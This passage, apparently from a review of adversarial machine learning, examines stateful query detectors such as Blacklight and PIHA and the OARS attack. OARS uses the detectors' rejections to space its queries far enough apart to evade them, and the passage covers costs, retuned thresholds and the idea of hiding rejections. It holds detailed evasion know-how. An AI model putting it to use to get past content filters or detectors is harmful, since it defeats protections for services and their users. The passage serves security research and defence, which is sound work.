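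It begins by quantizing the image, which means sorting its pixel values into a few wide bins:

Q(x) = ⌊((x + salt) mod 255) / q⌋

Here x is a pixel value from 0 to 255, q is the bin width, normally 50, and the salt is a secret random number that differs for each position in the image. For example, a value of 120 with a salt of 40 gives (120 + 40) / 50 = 3.2, which rounds down to bin 3. A value of 121 also falls in bin 3, and bin 4 starts at 160. The salt hides where the bins begin, so an attacker cannot look for values that a small change would push into the next bin. The classifier still receives the original image.

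Blacklight then puts the quantized values in one row and slides a 20-value window along it, one value at a time. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and therefore 3,053 overlapping windows. For larger images, the window is 50 values wide.

A cryptographic hash function, SHA-3 with a second secret salt, turns each window into a number that looks random. Identical windows give identical hashes, but changing a single quantized value gives a completely different hash. Nobody can work backwards from a hash to the pixels.

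Finally, Blacklight keeps the 50 largest hashes as the image's fingerprint. These act as a repeatable random sample of the windows. Two near-copies share most of their windows, and hence most of their 50 largest hashes. An attacker can't predict which windows the fingerprint will include without knowing the salt.

A collision occurs when a new fingerprint shares more than 25 of its 50 hashes with a stored one. Blacklight finds the best match by looking up each of the 50 hashes in an index and counting which earlier query turns up most often, so the time hardly depends on how many fingerprints are stored. With a million fingerprints stored, checking a CIFAR-10 image took 4 to 8 milliseconds on an ordinary desktop processor. Each fingerprint takes up 1.6 kilobytes, so a million fit in 2 gigabytes.

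A rough calculation shows why this catches NES at its default settings. With bins 50 steps wide, the noise moves only about one value in 200 into a different bin. If the changes are independent, about nine in ten windows of 20 values are unchanged, so a noisy copy should share around 45 of its 50 hashes with the image it came from.

When Blacklight detects a collision, it rejects the query but does not ban the account, because a ban would barely hinder an attacker with Sybil accounts. Li and colleagues point out that rejection protects the model only if the detector catches most of the attack's queries, because the model answers every query the detector misses.

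*PIHA* (Choi, Shin and Choi, 2023) introduced a second detector with a shared store and returned to perceptual hashing. As Feng and colleagues describe it, PIHA smooths the image, converts it to a colour format that separates brightness from colour, and divides it into blocks of 7 × 7 pixels. It then hashes each block using local binary patterns, which record whether each pixel's neighbours are brighter or darker than it. PIHA rejects a query if its hash differs from the nearest stored hash in no more than about 5 percent of positions.

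When Feng and colleagues ran standard attacks against PIHA's default version, HopSkipJump, QEBA, SurFree and Boundary all failed on three sets of photographs. Square succeeded on 23 to 29 percent of images, typically in three queries, which gave the detector little to compare. NES failed on CIFAR-10 but succeeded on 14 percent of ImageNet photographs and 39 percent of the face portraits in CelebA-HQ. The NES results are more troubling for PIHA. Each attack had to stop at its first collision, yet the successful ones on faces averaged 7,894 queries, so PIHA failed to match thousands of noisy copies of the same picture. This is possibly because neighbouring pixels in smooth areas such as skin are almost equally bright, so a little noise can reverse many of PIHA's comparisons.

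### Blacklight's original results

Li and colleagues tested Blacklight on handwritten digits, traffic signs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They used eight attacks, including NES in its score and label versions, Boundary, HopSkipJump, QEBA and SurFree. Each attack had a target label, could make up to 100,000 queries per image, and could continue after rejections. Without a detector, the attacks succeeded on 89 to 100 percent of CIFAR-10 images. With Blacklight, every attack failed on every image in all four tasks.

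Most attacks were first rejected after two to eight queries, and Blacklight flagged more than 96 percent of their queries overall. Boundary lasted longer, with its first rejection after 18 to 42 queries, and on the three tasks with smaller images, Blacklight missed about 36 percent of its queries. The attack still never succeeded, even with a million queries. Boundary probably gets more queries through because it starts from an unrelated picture and takes large steps at first, which keeps those queries far enough apart to pass. It must later take small steps to bring the image within the budget, and Blacklight rejects those.

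Blacklight wrongly flagged 0.37 percent of a million unrelated photographs from ImageNet. Li and colleagues also tested it on more difficult images, including 80,000 Flickr photographs for each of 20 everyday search terms, such as "teapot" and "daisy". It wrongly flagged an average of 0.37 percent of these, and 1.74 percent of frames from videos of celebrities.

These figures leave out exact duplicates, which Li and colleagues removed beforehand. Duplicates made up about 1.3 percent of the Flickr photographs and 5.7 percent of the video frames, and Blacklight would have rejected nearly all of them. Duplicates matter more with a shared store than with separate ones, because a user who uploads a popular picture may be rejected if a stranger recently uploaded it too. The user can also infer from the rejection that somebody else recently sent the picture, which could be a privacy problem if it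 is a medical scan or a private photograph.

### Tests with blinding and inside knowledge

Li and colleagues then attacked their own detector, Blacklight, starting with query blinding. They used the same noisy, shifted, rotated and zoomed queries that had disrupted several attacks even without a detector. Blacklight detected every blinded attack that would otherwise have succeeded.

An attack counts as detected here if Blacklight flags even one of its queries, which is easy when an attack sends thousands. The result therefore doesn't show how many blinded queries got through. Feng and colleagues later found that Square with blinding, which was not among the 2022 tests, can finish before Blacklight detects it. It beat Blacklight on 33 percent of CIFAR-10 images, 25 percent of ImageNet photographs and 14 percent of face portraits, with an average of only two queries. The other five attacks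 with blinding succeeded on at most 1 percent of images.

Sending fewer queries helped attackers only in extreme cases. Li and colleagues removed queries from recorded attacks to simulate future ones that might need only 50, and Blacklight still detected all of them except 11 percent of the Boundary runs. They also imagined an attacker who learns the exact gradient from every answer. One version of this attack took about three queries per image, and Blacklight missed 19 percent of those attacks.

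In the most elaborate test, the attacker first works out Blacklight's bin width and window length from its rejections. They send pairs of images that differ by a chosen amount, note whether the service rejects the second, and narrow down both settings by binary search. They then alter each attack query so that every window contains at least one value in a new bin. This succeeded on up to 25 percent of images with the quantization salt switched off, but never with it on.

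Li and colleagues next gave the attacker Blacklight's exact settings. The altered queries got past the detector, but the attacks still failed because the alterations made the answers useless for finding a direction. The researchers concluded that evading Blacklight conflicts with making progress.

The test supports a narrower conclusion, because the informed attacker altered the queries more than evasion requires. To change every window, the attacker must move at least one value in 20 by a full bin width, which shifts a CIFAR-10 image by about 2.4 in ℓ2 distance. But Blacklight lets a query through if half of its 50 hashes are new. By the same rough calculation as before, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 would leave only about one window in seven unchanged and move the image by about 1.1. That noise is still 20 times the NES default, but it moves the image less than half as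 far as the informed attacker did.

### Waiting for the store to clear

Li and colleagues expect an operator to empty Blacklight's store every day or two. A patient attacker could stop at each rejection, wait for the store to clear and then continue. Li and colleagues ran this attack 100 times for each of five methods on CIFAR-10 and counted the resets. ECO, the only method in the table not introduced earlier, uses scores and searches a limited set of changes instead of estimating gradients.

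| Attack | Average queries | Average resets | Time at one reset per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 1,121 | 1,092 | 3 years |
| Boundary | 6,160 | 2,285 | 6 years |
| NES, scores | 12,695 | 11,471 | 31 years |
| ECO | 16,591 | 16,590 | 45 years |
| NES, labels | 67,099 | 65,837 | 180 years |

The fastest attack took 1,092 resets, or about three years at one reset per day. Li and colleagues called this "highly impractical". Extra accounts would not shorten the wait, since all accounts share the same store.

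HopSkipJump made barely more than one query per reset, so the waiting time is roughly

days ≈ (queries needed / queries answered per reset) × days between resets.

The operator controls the last factor, the time between resets. Resetting every two days would double the wait to six years, while resetting hourly would cut it to about six and a half weeks. At 2 gigabytes per million images, most services can afford to keep a longer history. Even a service that receives 300 million images a day, the figure Li and colleagues give for Facebook, would need only about 600 gigabytes for each day of history. But a larger store gives harmless queries more chances to collide with stored ones.

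The number of queries depends on the attacker's goal and on the images. All five attacks in the table sought a particular wrong label. In the 2023 tests by Feng and colleagues, without the preliminary test, SurFree needed only about 96 queries to get any wrong label on a CIFAR-10 image, and Square about 17. At one answer per day, SurFree would take about three months and Square about two and a half weeks. The two sets of tests seem comparable, because HopSkipJump took about 1,000 queries in both. Larger images favor the defender. HopSkipJump needed 12,402 queries on ImageNet with no detector, which would take 34 years at one per day.

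The three-year wait is for a single image, but an attacker can work on many unrelated images at once because queries about one rarely collide with queries about another. Someone who started on 1,000 images together would still wait about three years for the first results, but would then have averaged nearly one adversarial example per day. This is too slow for a target that must be fooled next week. It might suit someone building up a stock of images to get past a content filter, provided the operator did not replace the classifier in the meantime.

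The estimate's weakest assumption is that a store will answer only about one query before the next rejection. HopSkipJump ran with its usual settings, which place queries much closer together than Blacklight allows. An attacker who could space them far enough apart to get 30 answers per reset would finish in about five weeks. OARS, the 2023 attack that uses rejections to find the necessary spacing, does not have to wait for resets.

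## Learning from rejections what the detector lets through (2023)

Blacklight and PIHA reject a query that collides with a stored one and answer any other query normally. An attacker can therefore send two images a known distance apart and learn from the response to the second whether that distance is enough to avoid a collision. Feng and colleagues based an attack on this, called Oracle-guided Adaptive Rejection Sampling (OARS). The attacker first uses rejections to find how far apart queries must be, then runs an ordinary attack, such as NES or HopSkipJump, with its queries spaced that far apart.

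In security, an oracle is a system whose yes-or-no answers help an attacker uncover something hidden. For example, some encryption systems pad a message to a fixed length before encrypting it, and the receiving server returns an error if the padding looks wrong after decryption. Vaudenay showed in *Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding* (2002) that these errors can let an attacker decrypt the message without learning the key. The attacker changes one byte of the encrypted text, trying up to 256 values until the error goes away, and calculates the original byte from the value that worked. Decrypting a 16-byte block this way takes at most about 4,096 attempts.

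A detector's rejections are less exact than padding errors. Whether a noisy image collides depends on the noise and on what is already in the query store, so the attacker has to repeat each test and estimate a rate. But the attacker also needs to learn much less. Li and colleagues had already tested an attacker who used rejections to work out Blacklight's bin width and window length, and the secret salt defeated that attack. OARS needs only a distance, which is how much random noise it takes to push enough values into new bins. The salt hides where the bins begin but hardly affects that distance.

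The attacker doesn't need to know which detector the service uses, or whether it uses one. Feng and colleagues kept each detector running throughout their tests, so it could reject the attacker's trial queries as well as the attack itself.

### One changed setting

Feng, Hooda and colleagues (2023) had already broken Blacklight in a simpler way. In the first version of *Investigating Stateful Defenses Against Black-Box Adversarial Examples*, released in March 2023, they ran standard NES and changed only the size of its noise. They used 64 noisy copies per gradient estimate and up to 200 steps, or about 13,000 queries per image, and counted any wrong label as a success. The attack continued after rejections.

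The paper reports the classifier's accuracy under attack. The table converts this into the approximate share of correctly classified images that the attack fooled, based on 500 images from CIFAR-10 and 100 from ImageNet. The collision rates are averages over successful attacks.

| Noise per pixel value (σ) | CIFAR-10 images fooled | CIFAR-10 collisions | ImageNet images fooled | ImageNet collisions |
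|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (default) | 10% | 95.6% | 7% | 95.6% |
| 0.005 | 23% | 89.4% | 71% | 0.8% |
| 0.01 | 93% | 2.4% | 64% | 0.8% |
| 0.05 | 93% | 0.6% | 36% | 0.9% |

On CIFAR-10, ten times the default noise was enough to break Blacklight. That much noise is still only about two and a half brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

Noise of 0.005 gave very different results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, probably because Blacklight uses windows of 20 values on CIFAR-10 and 50 on ImageNet. If the changes are independent, this noise leaves about 62 percent of the 20-value windows unchanged but only about 30 percent of the 50-value windows. Blacklight reports a collision when more than half of the hashes match, so it catches most of the noisy copies on CIFAR-10 but misses most of them on ImageNet.

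More noise than necessary can also hurt the attack. On ImageNet, the attack's success rate fell from 71 to 36 percent as the noise rose from 0.005 to 0.05, even though almost no queries collided at either setting. Larger noise makes the gradient estimate worse, so the attacker wants the smallest noise that gets past the detector. That amount depends on the detector and the images.

In the same version of the paper, Feng and colleagues automated the choice with adaptive forms of NES and Boundary. OARS extends this to six attacks and adds a way to replace queries that the detector rejects.

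### The adapt stage

An attack draws its random changes from what Feng and colleagues call a proposal distribution. For NES, this is a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, so adapting it means choosing σ. If u is a random direction and α is the collision rate that the attacker will tolerate, the attacker wants

σ* = min { σ : P(x + σu collides) ≤ α }.

The attacker estimates σ* by binary search. They send a batch of noisy copies with σ set to the midpoint of the current range and count the rejections. If the collision rate is acceptable, they search the lower half for a smaller σ, and if it is too high, they search the upper half.

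For NES on CIFAR-10, Feng and colleagues set the range from 0.05 to 0.5, with ten rounds of 20 queries and no tolerated collisions. The search therefore takes up to 200 queries. Suppose a detector catches copies with noise below 0.12 and misses the rest. The first rounds would go like this:

| Round | Noise tested | Rejections | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.275 | none | 0.05 to 0.275 |
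| 2 | 0.163 | none | 0.05 to 0.163 |
| 3 | 0.106 | some | 0.106 to 0.163 |
| 4 | 0.134 | none | 0.106 to 0.134 |
| 5 | 0.120 | none | 0.106 to 0.120 |

The next five rounds test values just below 0.12, and the detector rejects copies in each. After ten rounds, the remaining range is less than 0.0005 wide, and the attacker uses its upper end, about 0.1203.

A real detector doesn't have such a sharp cutoff, and 20 queries give only a rough estimate of a collision rate. If 5 percent of copies collide at some noise level, a batch of 20 has no collisions about 36 percent of the time, so the attacker may accept a noise level that still causes a few collisions. A stricter test would need larger batches, but OARS can still work despite these errors because it replaces rejected queries later.

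On ImageNet, the NES search begins at 0.01 and allows a collision rate of 5 percent, or one rejection in a batch of 20. The search ranges depend on the dataset but not on the detector, because the attacker may not know which detector the service uses. These ranges can make the attack noisier than necessary. The CIFAR-10 range starts at 0.05, although 0.01 had already been enough to beat Blacklight in the March tests. Against a detector that weak, the search ends near the bottom of its range and cannot find the smallest value that would work.

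One noise setting can keep hundreds of queries apart because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and random directions in that many dimensions are almost perpendicular to one another. With noise of 0.12, each copy is about 6.7 from the original image in ℓ2 distance, and any two copies are about 9.4 from each other. Copies that are far enough from the original are therefore usually far enough from one another, even as the attack adds more copies.

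### The resample stage

After choosing σ, the attacker begins the attack. Whenever the detector rejects a noisy copy, the attacker discards it, draws new noise and tries again. This is a form of rejection sampling, a statistical method that draws candidates from an easily sampled distribution and keeps only those that pass a test, which in this case is the detector.

If a fraction c of queries collide, getting n answers takes about

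n / (1 − c)

queries. For a gradient estimate with 64 copies, a collision rate of 5 percent raises the cost from 64 to about 67 queries. A rate of 50 percent doubles it to 128.

Resampling without adapting would work poorly for NES at its default noise. At the 95.6 percent collision rate in the March tests, getting 64 answers would take about 1,450 queries. OARS limits NES to five tries for each copy, and all five would collide about 80 percent of the time, leaving the attacker with about 13 of the 64 answers at each step. Adapting without resampling is less of a problem because the attacker would lose only the few copies that still collide, though each missing answer makes the estimate a little worse.

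Discarding rejected copies should not bias the gradient estimate much. Blacklight rejects a copy based on how the noise changes the image's fingerprint, not on whether the noise raises or lowers the classifier's score, so the noise directions of the accepted copies are still close to a random sample.

OARS also avoids the main weakness of query blinding, which is that the attacker records each answer for an image they did not send. With OARS, the attacker knows exactly which noise they sent and pairs each score with that noise. This holds even when σ is large, although a large σ gives less local information about the model.

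### Taking longer steps

The attacker also has to avoid collisions after estimating a gradient, because the next image may be too close to the last. The March version of adaptive NES handles this by doubling the step size after several rejections in a row and halving it when the rejections stop. OARS can search for a step size the same way it searches for σ. For NES on ImageNet, Feng and colleagues search between 0.00005 and 0.1 and tolerate a collision rate of 13 percent, which allows at most two rejections in a batch of 20.

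On CIFAR-10, both ends of the NES step range are 0.1, so the step size is fixed at ten times the usual value. The perturbation budget lets each pixel value differ from the original by at most 0.05 in either direction. A step of 0.1 can therefore move any value from one edge of the budget to the other, and the attack cuts off whatever goes beyond the edge. After the first step, every value is at an edge, except where the limits of the pixel scale prevent it. Each later step changes only the values for which the estimated direction has reversed.

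If a quarter of the values reverse, the image moves by 0.1 × √768 ≈ 2.8 in ℓ2 distance, five times as far as with an ordinary NES step. Gradient estimates from a few dozen copies are unreliable, so many values probably reverse from one step to the next. These reversals make the attack's path less direct but help keep the images apart.

Square doesn't estimate gradients, so its step is the only thing to adapt. The standard attack uses shrinking squares, which leave most of the image and most of Blacklight's windows unchanged. By a rough calculation, a single square must be at least half as wide as a CIFAR-10 image to change half of the windows.

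Feng and colleagues search two settings that control Square's changes. One ranges from 1 to 32 on CIFAR-10 and is presumably the width of a square, since the images are 32 pixels wide. Resampling suits Square well because its proposals are already random. If the detector rejects one square, the attacker can try another place or colour, up to 300 times per step on photographs. But large squares cannot make the fine adjustments that Square relies on later in an attack.

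### Finding the boundary with fewer queries

HopSkipJump uses all three basic operations, and a detector interferes with each of them. To estimate a gradient, OARS searches for the size of HopSkipJump's noise over ten rounds of 20 queries. It tolerates a collision rate of 5 percent and allows up to 20 tries for each noisy copy. On CIFAR-10, it searches sizes from 1 to 2. These appear to be ℓ2 distances from the current image, because noise of 2 per pixel value would be larger than the whole pixel scale. A distance of 1 corresponds to noise of about 0.018 per value.

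HopSkipJump already has a rule that chooses its step size by trying progressively different lengths. Feng and colleagues therefore set no search range for its steps on photographs, but they allow up to five tries.

The boundary search is harder to adapt because it needs queries that get closer together. Suppose the attacker begins with an original image and a misclassified one that are 16 apart, and the detector rejects any query less than 1 from a stored one. The first query is the midpoint, 8 from each image. The next three are 4, 2 and 1 from the nearest earlier query, and all of them get through. The fifth is 0.5 away, so the detector rejects it.

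The attacker now knows the boundary's position to within a distance of 1, whereas an undisturbed search with 18 halvings would have narrowed this to 0.00006. The next gradient estimate has to start from this less exact position. The attacker can infer a direction from the labels only if some noisy copies fall on each side of the boundary, which is less likely when the starting point is farther from it.

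Boundary needs no separate search for its settings because the standard attack already adjusts the size of its random steps according to the labels it gets back. In the March version, Feng and colleagues use this adjustment to make the steps larger when the detector rejects too many of them. If the detector rejects the moves back towards the original image, the attack skips them for that round and keeps the best image from the random steps.

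When a query is rejected, the attack can therefore continue without finding a replacement for it. But it needs more rounds, because the rounds that skip the second move make no direct progress towards the original.

### Results on photographs and malware

Feng and colleagues tested OARS against four detectors: the 2019 detector, Blacklight, PIHA and IIoT-SDA (2022). IIoT-SDA protects a classifier that looks for malicious software on industrial devices. The detector arranges a program's code as a grid of numbers and encodes the grid with a neural network. Like the 2019 detector, it has a separate store for each account, but it averages over 11 neighbours instead of 50 and rejects queries instead of banning accounts.

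The tests used CIFAR-10, ImageNet, CelebA-HQ and a malware dataset, with 100 inputs per setting and a limit of 100,000 queries per input. On multiple datasets, the best OARS attack against each detector succeeded almost every time. Against Blacklight, standard NES failed on every CIFAR-10 and ImageNet image, while NES with OARS succeeded on 99 percent of the CIFAR-10 images and 100 percent of the ImageNet images.

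Feng and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 test against Blacklight with 1,000 images. The table compares those results with their smaller test of query blinding. All six standard attacks had a success rate of zero. The last column gives the number of queries each attack needed against the 2019 detector when the attacker replaced banned accounts. Apart from about 50 preliminary queries, this is close to the number needed with no detector.

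| Attack | Success with blinding | Success with OARS | Queries with OARS | Queries against the 2019 detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | at most 1% | 96% | 1,585 | 861 |
| Square | 33% | 93% | 206 | 67 |
| HopSkipJump | at most 1% | 86% | 1,573 | 1,063 |
| QEBA | at most 1% | 97% | 1,324 | 948 |
| SurFree | at most 1% | 83% | 149 | 146 |
| Boundary | at most 1% | 99% | 2,819 | 680 |

The larger test, with 1,000 images, is good evidence that the high success rates were not luck. The statistical margin of error is about two percentage points for HopSkipJump and SurFree, and less for the others. The test also shows that returning only labels did not protect the CIFAR-10 classifier. Boundary, which uses only labels, did best, although it needed about four times as many queries as before.

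On larger images, some label-only attacks did much worse. Against Blacklight on ImageNet, HopSkipJump with OARS succeeded on 50 percent of images and Boundary on 38 percent. With 100 images per test, each figure has a margin of error of about ten points, so the difference between these two attacks may be chance, but the gap between them and NES is far too large to be. Hiding the scores would prevent an attacker from using NES or Square, leaving only attacks that are less certain to work.

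HopSkipJump succeeds less often on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, which may be because ImageNet attacks need more queries to begin with. Feng and colleagues note that attacks generally need more queries as the number of classes and the size of the input grow, so less exact steps may use up the query limit before the attack is finished. It seems less likely that the detector leaves HopSkipJump too little room on ImageNet, since the noise range there is 1.5 to 5 and the perturbation budget is about 19 in ℓ2 distance. On CIFAR-10, the noise range is 1 to 2 and the budget is only 2.77.

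A later rerun of the attack in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* also had mixed results on ImageNet, but it succeeded on none of the 20 CIFAR-10 images.

The malware tests extend the result to a different kind of classifier, but success there is harder to interpret because an attacker must fool the classifier without breaking the program. Altering a program's code may stop it from running, whereas a photograph with slightly altered pixels is still usable.

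### A trial on text

Feng and colleagues also tried the approach on a classifier for film reviews. The standard attack in this test, TextFooler, removes words one at a time to find which matter most, then replaces those with synonyms, so each query is almost identical to the last. On 100 reviews, Blacklight cut TextFooler's success rate from 100 percent to zero.

Text has no direct equivalent to noise of a chosen size, so Feng and colleagues measured the distance between two passages by the number of edits separating them. They used rejections to find how many edits a query needed to get past the detector, then inserted or removed spaces and words until the query differed from the original by that many edits. This raised the attack's success rate to 78 percent.

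The attack changed 20 percent of the words on average, or 40 words in a 200-word review. A reader would probably notice that many missing words and stray spaces, even if the review kept its meaning. Feng and colleagues describe the result as preliminary and leave smaller changes to future work. It shows that an attacker can learn how far apart text queries must be to avoid detection by Blacklight, but not that readers would overlook the changes in the finished attack.

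### The cost of the extra queries

In the main CIFAR-10 test, NES with OARS needed about 1,540 queries against Blacklight, compared with roughly 900 against a classifier with no detector. The detector added about 640 queries, or 70 percent. A single search for σ accounts for up to 200 of these, and the rest must come from other changes, such as replacing rejected copies and working with noisier gradient estimates.

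At the commercial prices that Feng and colleagues used, those 640 extra queries would cost less than $1. The extra cost varies by attack, and the largest they report is about $18, enough for fewer than 18,000 queries, for a targeted HopSkipJump attack on ImageNet. A standard attack that used its full limit of 100,000 queries would cost more than $100 by their estimate and would usually fail.

These costs leave out failed attacks, because the query counts are averages over successes. This hardly matters for NES on CIFAR-10, where 99 percent of attacks succeeded, but it matters much more for HopSkipJump on ImageNet, where half failed. If each failed attack used the full 100,000 queries, failures would add more than $100 to the cost of each adversarial example. For Boundary, with a success rate of 38 percent, they would add about 163,000 queries per success. An attacker could reduce this by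 giving up early, but would need a way to tell which attacks were going to fail.

The attacker also has to choose the search ranges before the first attack. Feng and colleagues started with cautious settings, watched whether the attack made progress on one or two images, and adjusted the settings. This usually took about ten rounds of 100 queries and less than 15 minutes. These 1,000 queries are needed only once per dataset, so for an attacker who wants 100 adversarial examples, they add only ten queries per example.

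Feng and colleagues based the ranges on values that normally work on undefended models. An attacker can do the same with a model of their own, but if that model is a poor match for the target, the ranges could be less suitable. The attacker might then need more queries to adjust them, or might miss the best noise level.

The search needs few resources partly because Blacklight and PIHA reject queries without penalizing the account that sent them. The attacker can collect as many rejections as the search needs and still use the same account for the attack. Where the attacker loses an account with each rejection, as with the 2019 detector, spreading ordinary queries over several accounts may take fewer accounts. Feng and colleagues suggest using the two-account test to learn which kind of store the service has, then comparing the resources OARS needs with the number of queries each account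 allows.

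## Why retuning the detectors did not stop the attack (2023)

An operator who learns about OARS might change the detector's settings, replace its fingerprint, add a second detector or hide the rejections. Feng and colleagues tested the first three against OARS, mostly using Blacklight and CIFAR-10 images. Each time, the attacker searched again for a safe distance between queries, as a real attacker could.

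### A stricter threshold

Blacklight measures the distance between two images as the share of their 50 hashes that differ. Its default threshold is 0.5, so two images collide if they share more than 25 hashes. Feng and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.7, so that sharing more than 15 hashes was enough for a collision. All six OARS attacks still succeeded on more than 63 percent of images, compared with at least 81 percent at the default setting.

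The change also raised the false positive rate from 0.2 to 0.9 percent on about a million small photographs. With that increase, a service that receives a million harmless queries a day would wrongly reject 7,000 more of them each day.

A formula that Li and colleagues derived for Blacklight helps to explain why the attacks survived. If D of an image's N windows change, the probability of a collision is at most

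Q⁺(D) = Σ C(N − D, k) · C(D, S − k) / C(N, S), summed over k from T + 1 to S.

Here S is the number of hashes in a fingerprint, T is the number that can match without a collision, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The formula gives the chance of drawing more than T unchanged windows when picking S windows at random. In tests on CIFAR-10, the real collision rate was close to this limit. With S = 50 and N = 3,053, the formula gives approximately:

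| Windows unchanged | Collisions at threshold 0.5 (T = 25) | Collisions at threshold 0.7 (T = 15) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | almost 100% |
| 40% | 6% | 90% |
| 20% | almost 0% | 3% |

At either threshold, detection collapses over a narrow range of noise levels. The stricter threshold only moves that range to somewhat noisier queries, and OARS finds it by searching. Feng and colleagues compared thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 and found that the attack queries moved farther apart as the threshold rose.

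By a rough calculation, the stricter threshold raises the noise at which half of the copies collide from about 0.007 to 0.012 per pixel value. The OARS search for NES on CIFAR-10 starts at 0.05, which changes more than 99 percent of the windows, so the stricter threshold should make no difference to NES's noisy copies. It probably does more to hinder attacks that rely on small steps.

Li and colleagues had tested the same change against attackers with larger perturbation budgets, where it looked worthwhile. With four times the usual budget, the share of Boundary attacks that Blacklight detected rose from 40 to 95 percent, although the share for HopSkipJump stayed at 40 percent. But those attackers ran their usual algorithms and did not try to find the new threshold.

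### Different bins and windows

Feng and colleagues next changed the width of the bins Blacklight sorts pixel values into and the length of the windows it hashes. They reset the threshold each time to keep the false positive rate at 0.2 percent. The table gives the success rates of the OARS attacks on CIFAR-10. The original column labels appear to swap the two settings, since Blacklight's default is a bin width of 50 and a window of 20 values.

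| Attack | Default | Bin width 20 | Bin width 100 | Window of 10 | Window of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 99% | 97% | 97% | 96% | 98% |
| Square | 93% | 93% | 94% | 93% | 97% |
| HopSkipJump | 82% | 88% | 89% | 85% | 91% |
| QEBA | 86% | 100% | 96% | 95% | 100% |
| SurFree | 81% | 99% | 81% | 80% | 97% |
| Boundary | 98% | 94% | 99% | 99% | 89% |

Every attack succeeded at least 80 percent of the time in every configuration. Small differences between columns mean little, because QEBA's success rate at the default setting was 86 percent in this test but 98 percent in the same paper's main results.

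Narrower bins and longer windows make a fingerprint easier to disturb, and SurFree did much better against detectors that used them. Wider bins and shorter windows should have the opposite effect, but they hardly slowed the attacks, possibly because they also make unrelated images match more often. Keeping the false positive rate at 0.2 percent then requires a less strict threshold, which cancels the gain.

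Services that receive many security-camera stills would need to make Blacklight less strict rather than stricter, to avoid flagging legitimate images. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* tested Blacklight on a stream of 5,000 ordinary images, 2,000 security-camera stills and the first 50 queries from each of 20 attacks. At the default settings, the false positive rate was 31 percent with CIFAR-10 images and 42 percent with ImageNet images, mostly because of the stills. A search for better settings led to narrower bins, which reduced both rates to zero. But they also reduced detection of standard attack queries from 97 to 67 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 91 to 54 percent on ImageNet.

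### Other fingerprints and a second detector

Feng and colleagues replaced Blacklight's fingerprint with perceptual hashes, which are designed to survive changes such as added noise. NES with OARS still succeeded on 99 percent of images against the widely used PHash and on 96 percent against PDQ, which Facebook developed for matching images.

One likely reason is that OARS can raise the noise as high as 0.5, or half of the pixel scale. The noisy copies don't have to look like the original image, as long as the attack can still find a useful direction from their scores.

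This test covered two ready-made hashes, so a better feature extractor might still stop the attack. *AdvQDet* (2024) introduced a detector built on a specially adapted image encoder and reported that all six OARS attacks failed against it.

Feng and colleagues also ran Blacklight and PIHA together, rejecting a query if either detector found a collision. The standard attacks all failed. The table shows the success rates of OARS against the pair and against each detector alone, using 100 CIFAR-10 images per test.

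| Attack | Blacklight | PIHA | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 99% | 83% | 81% |
| Square | 93% | 99% | 95% |
| HopSkipJump | 82% | 76% | 67% |
| QEBA | 98% | 95% | 91% |
| SurFree | 81% | 67% | 63% |
| Boundary | 98% | 90% | 89% |

Adding Blacklight to PIHA lowered the attack success rates by one to nine percentage points, which could be chance with so few images. OARS needed no changes because it searches for a single distance that gets queries past both detectors. If PIHA requires the larger distance, queries that get past it will usually get past Blacklight too.

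The pair also rejects every harmless query that either detector would reject. Its false positive rate is therefore at least the higher of the two detectors' rates, and could be as high as their sum.

### How far the result extends beyond images

The malware tests give the best evidence that OARS works on other kinds of data, because Feng and colleagues ran all six attacks there against a detector with a learned encoder. OARS raised the success rate from zero to 100 percent for HopSkipJump and QEBA, and from 10 to 97 percent for NES. Boundary reached only 30 percent with OARS. SurFree already succeeded 91 percent of the time without OARS, and 98 percent with it.

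The evidence from text is more limited, since the film review trial used only one attack and one detector. The two tests suggest that an attacker can use visible rejections to find a safe distance for data other than images, but they don't show that the finished programs or reviews would be usable.

### Hiding the rejection

An operator could deprive OARS of its signal by answering colliding queries with random labels or noisy scores. Feng and colleagues discussed this option but did not test it. Li and colleagues had considered giving deliberately biased answers in Blacklight but decided against it, partly because the operator would need more computation and have to track its past answers.

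False answers do more damage to a gradient estimate than missing ones. If a fraction c of an attacker's queries collide and the service rejects them openly, the attacker discards them and needs 1/(1 − c) times as many queries as usual. If the service returns random labels instead, the attacker averages false answers in with the real ones. This multiplies the useful signal by 1 − c but leaves the random error about the same size, so the attacker needs about 1/(1 − c)² times as many queries.

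Standard NES has a 95.6 percent collision rate against Blacklight, and at that rate hiding the rejections would raise this multiplier from about 23 to 520. At a collision rate of 5 percent, it would rise only from 1.05 to 1.11. Random labels therefore do little to slow an attacker who has already found a safe distance, so the operator has to prevent the search for that distance.

A defense that returns fake answers instead of rejections will have difficulty hiding collisions if the fake answers look different from real ones. For example, the attacker could choose a picture that a ten-class model confidently labels "dog" and send 20 noisy copies. Nearly all should come back as "dog" if none collide, but only about two if all collide and the fake labels are random. The attacker can then run the usual search, counting wrong labels instead of rejections.

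Strong noise can change the label without a collision, which makes this test less reliable. But the resulting errors will often fall in a few classes, whereas random labels spread evenly over all ten. The attacker can also collect any number of fake answers for comparison, because sending the same image twice always causes a collision. A defender could prevent this by repeating the answer it gave to the stored query.

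Random labels also create errors, because an unaltered picture sent a second time may get the wrong label. On a ten-class task, the repeat is mislabelled 90 percent of the time. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label needs about ten repeats on average, or about 1,000 on a task with 1,000 classes.

This could defeat a filter that decides whether to publish each uploaded picture. It is less useful to someone who needs an image that will fool the classifier later, because the error depends on what is in the query store. Harmless users would also suffer, because they may believe a random label, whereas they would know something went wrong if their query were rejected.

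Noisy scores avoid these errors if the highest score stays with the correct class. Some defenses alter the scores for every query, so they don't need to detect collisions. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a comparison of black-box attacks and defenses, describes one that adds random noise and another, Adversarial Attack on Attackers, that changes the scores to point attackers in the wrong direction. The operator has to limit random noise to avoid losing too much accuracy. A defense that changes the scores but never the winning label has no effect on attacks that use only labels, such as HopSkipJump and Boundary.

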